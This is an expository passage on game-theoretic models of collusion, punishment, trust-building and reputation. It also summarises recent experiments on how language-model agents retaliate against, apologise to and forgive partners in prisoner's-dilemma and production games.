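Sometimes an agent can't see what its partner did. Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that hold back production to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean that someone cheated or that demand was weak. Whenever the price falls below a certain level, all the firms produce more for a fixed number of periods, which lowers everyone's profit, and then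 go back to the agreement.

In equilibrium no firm cheats, because cheating would make a price war more likely. Price wars still happen, since weak demand can also push prices low enough to start one. The firms can work out that nobody has cheated, but they have to carry out the punishment anyway. If they excused every low price as the result of weak demand, cheating would become profitable.

An example with the test machines shows how much this can waste. Suppose A and B earn 5, 3, 1 or 0 in each round, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but see only whether a job was lost. Hardware faults cause a loss in 5 per cent of rounds when both cooperate, and the rate rises to 50 per cent when one cheats. The payoffs are averages that already account for the chance of a loss. After every loss, both stop cooperating for a fixed number of rounds and earn 1 each per round.

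With a discount factor of 0.9, the punishment has to last four rounds, because an agent would still gain slightly by cheating if the punishment lasted only three. On average, the agents cooperate for 20 rounds before a fault sets off four rounds of punishment, so they spend a sixth of their time punishing each other even though neither ever cheats.

Better evidence would reduce the need for punishment. If the companies could identify most hardware faults, so that only 1 per cent of honest rounds looked suspicious, three rounds of punishment would be enough, and the agents would spend only about 3 per cent of their time on it. A log of who had taken each machine might remove the need to punish innocent partners, provided that both agents used the same rule to read it.

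### Leaving for a new partner

So far, B's alternative to working with A has been to work alone. If partners are easy to find, B has less reason to put up with breaches, but A also has less reason to avoid them, because it could cheat B, leave before B can respond, and do the same to the next partner.

*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Takako Fujiwara-Greve and Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) models a relationship that either partner can end after any round. Both then meet strangers who know nothing about their past. If strangers cooperated fully from the beginning, players would always do better by cheating and leaving. One solution is for new partners to go through a trust-building period, in which they earn little, before they start to cooperate. A cheat then has to repeat this period with each new partner.

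Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, new partners are available immediately, and both partners defect during the trust-building rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that already cooperates with its partner can expect a total discounted payoff of 30 if they continue. The table shows what it can get if it instead cheats, leaves and starts again with a new partner.

| Trust-building rounds | Value of a new relationship | Value of cheating and then starting one |
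|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 32.0 |
| 1 | 28.0 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 26.2 | 28.6 |

Two rounds are enough to deter cheating, but they also set back honest agents, who have to build trust from the beginning when their partners disappear for innocent reasons.

Experienced partners may also have learned how to work together. Sylvain Chassang's *Building Routines* (2010) models two partners, one of whom doesn't know when and how the other is able to help. At first, the uninformed partner can't tell whether the other is unable to help or unwilling, so it sometimes has to punish an honest failure to discourage laziness. With experience, it gets better at recognising what the other could have done, and less of this wasteful punishment is needed.

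In Chassang's model, partners may stop learning before they have found the best way to cooperate, because learning about new options would bring more uncertainty and punishment. They settle into a routine, and equally capable pairs can end up with routines of very different quality. A partner that knows B's jobs is worth more than a stranger, so some disputes are worth tolerating. But if A and B are stuck in a poor routine, B might eventually do better with a new partner, even if A has always acted in good faith.

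### Judging a stranger by its record

Trust-building would matter less if strangers could check each other's past behavior. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies a large population in which agents meet new partners every round and see a small random sample of each partner's past actions. A few agents are *committed types*, which follow a fixed strategy even if it lowers their payoff.

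When cooperation is possible and agents see at least two of a partner's past actions, essentially only one pattern of behaviour supports it. Agents cooperate if they see no defections, defect some of the time if they see exactly one, and always defect if they see two or more. This rule is lenient towards agents with a single defection on record but still gives every agent a reason to avoid defecting.

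Refusing to cooperate with partners who have bad records can sustain cooperation only if agents gain more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fail this test, because defection gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. Partners with clean records are then the better targets, so an agent with a bad record would be treated better than an honest one, and the only stable outcome is that everybody defects. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −1, defection gains 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, so cooperation can last.

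A fuller record does not necessarily solve the problem. Heller and Mohlin also let agents see what a partner's past opponents did, or only whether an interaction had ended in conflict. In both cases, cooperation is stable only if a defector gains less than half of what its cooperative partner loses. The usual payoffs again fail this condition, because the defector gains 2 and its partner loses 3. When agents see only that there was a conflict, an innocent victim's record looks as bad as the offender's, and distrust spreads from one pair to the next.

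A record that shows only what an agent did when its opponent cooperated works for every version of the prisoner's dilemma. Because it leaves out how the agent treated defectors, agents can punish them without damaging their own reputations.

Such a record would be hard to keep in the machine pool. After the clash at minute twelve, each agent's log shows a violation by the other. To decide who cooperated, somebody has to determine whether the ten-minute or the thirty-minute rule applied. A reputation system that accepts complaints without checking them could therefore exclude honest agents from the pool for following a different version of the rule. Recording the rule version with each complaint would help later partners see what kind of dispute it was.

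### Retaliation and apology in language models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how language models respond to a breach. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites studies of people and language models to support the view that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (April 2026) includes one of the few tests that follow an agent through both retaliation and reconciliation. An agent running Gemini Pro and another player each chose how much to produce, and a higher total lowered the profit on each unit. Each had settled on 3.75 units, which maximized their joint profit.

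In round 6, the researchers made the other player produce 5.625 units, and the agent raised its own output to 5. They then cut the other player's output to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75. The paper calls the other player's cut an apology, but it contained no words and worked more like compensation, because at these quantities the agent earned 32.8 and the other player 21.9, compared with 28.1 each under full cooperation.

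The paper interprets the agent's response as tit-for-tat retaliation driven by a dislike of inequality. But each player would also produce 5 units in the ordinary equilibrium without cooperation, and 5 is close to the most profitable reply to 5.625, which is about 4.7. Choosing 5 instead lowered the agent's profit by only 0.1. The agent may have meant to punish its partner, or it may have just stopped cooperating. The paper's cooperative prompt for its other game also tells agents to punish exploitation. The paper shows only one run of this test, which shows that such an agent can return to cooperation but not how often it will.

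*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) provides much more data. The researchers chose who had defected in an earlier round of a prisoner's dilemma and gave that result to pairs of agents. Each agent could then apologise in up to 30 words. After seeing each other's messages, both chose whether to cooperate next. The two agents in a pair always ran the same model.

In one of the experiments, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking over some of the partner's penalty points. The table shows the results of this experiment. The first column of results covers agents that had cooperated while their partner defected, and the other columns cover cases where only the agent whose apology the researchers tracked had defected.

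| Model | Wronged agents that defected next | Offenders that paid compensation | Both cooperated after compensation | Both cooperated after an apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 2 of 60 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 | (only one case) |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 28 of 60 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 39 of 60 | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 59 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | (no cases) |

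The Gemini results are the best sign that compensation can help. Offenders cooperated after every apology, but their partners usually cooperated only if they had been compensated. The agents chose when to compensate, so other differences between the cases with and without compensation could also have mattered. Mistral offenders, however, always compensated their partners and were almost never forgiven. Claude pairs cooperated less often after compensation than after an apology alone.

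The messages suggest that some of these failures were misunderstandings. The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B. In several exchanges, Claude proposed that both agents choose Option A and described this as cooperation. Mistral apologised in all 30 cases where the tracked agent had cooperated and its partner had defected. It encouraged both sides to choose Option A and then chose it every time. A partner could easily take this for a false promise, although the agent did what it had proposed. An apology would be easier to check if it named both the option and the intended outcome, such as "I will leave your job running for thirty minutes".

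Ufeoshi and colleagues also asked agents to choose a reason for their decision to apologise or not. In the experiment without compensation, when agents had some history, those that had defected alone often said they wanted to repair trust. Both agents then cooperated in about 74 per cent of these cases for Claude, but only about 23 per cent for Mistral. The stated reason is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do unless its partner also knows how that model tends to behave.

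Each test ended after one further choice, so the results don't show whether renewed cooperation would last or whether a partner could exploit GPT-5.5's readiness to forgive. The defections were also part of the prompt, and an agent might respond differently to a breach it had actually committed or suffered.

How much an agent remembers may also matter. *The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that longer recall makes language models less inclined to cooperate. But with explicit reasoning turned off, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma, whether they could see no past rounds or 80. Forgetting old breaches may therefore help some models, while others might need a better memory to notice that a partner keeps cheating.

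There is less evidence about when language models leave a partner. The agents in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) could end a match and move on to a new opponent, but the study did not examine partner choice in depth. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared fixed partners with changing ones. In both settings, all five small open models it tested cooperated at different rates from people, so people's behaviour is a poor basis for predicting how these models will behave.

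Whether an agent should stay or leave depends on how long the relationship is likely to last and how much cooperation is worth. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an earlier study in which language models cooperated at high rates but hardly responded to changes in either factor. It also reviews work in which GPT-4 tended not to forgive even one defection and ignored the chance that the game would continue. A designer could have the model estimate how likely an agreement is, then use ordinary code to compare that estimate with the threshold for leaving.
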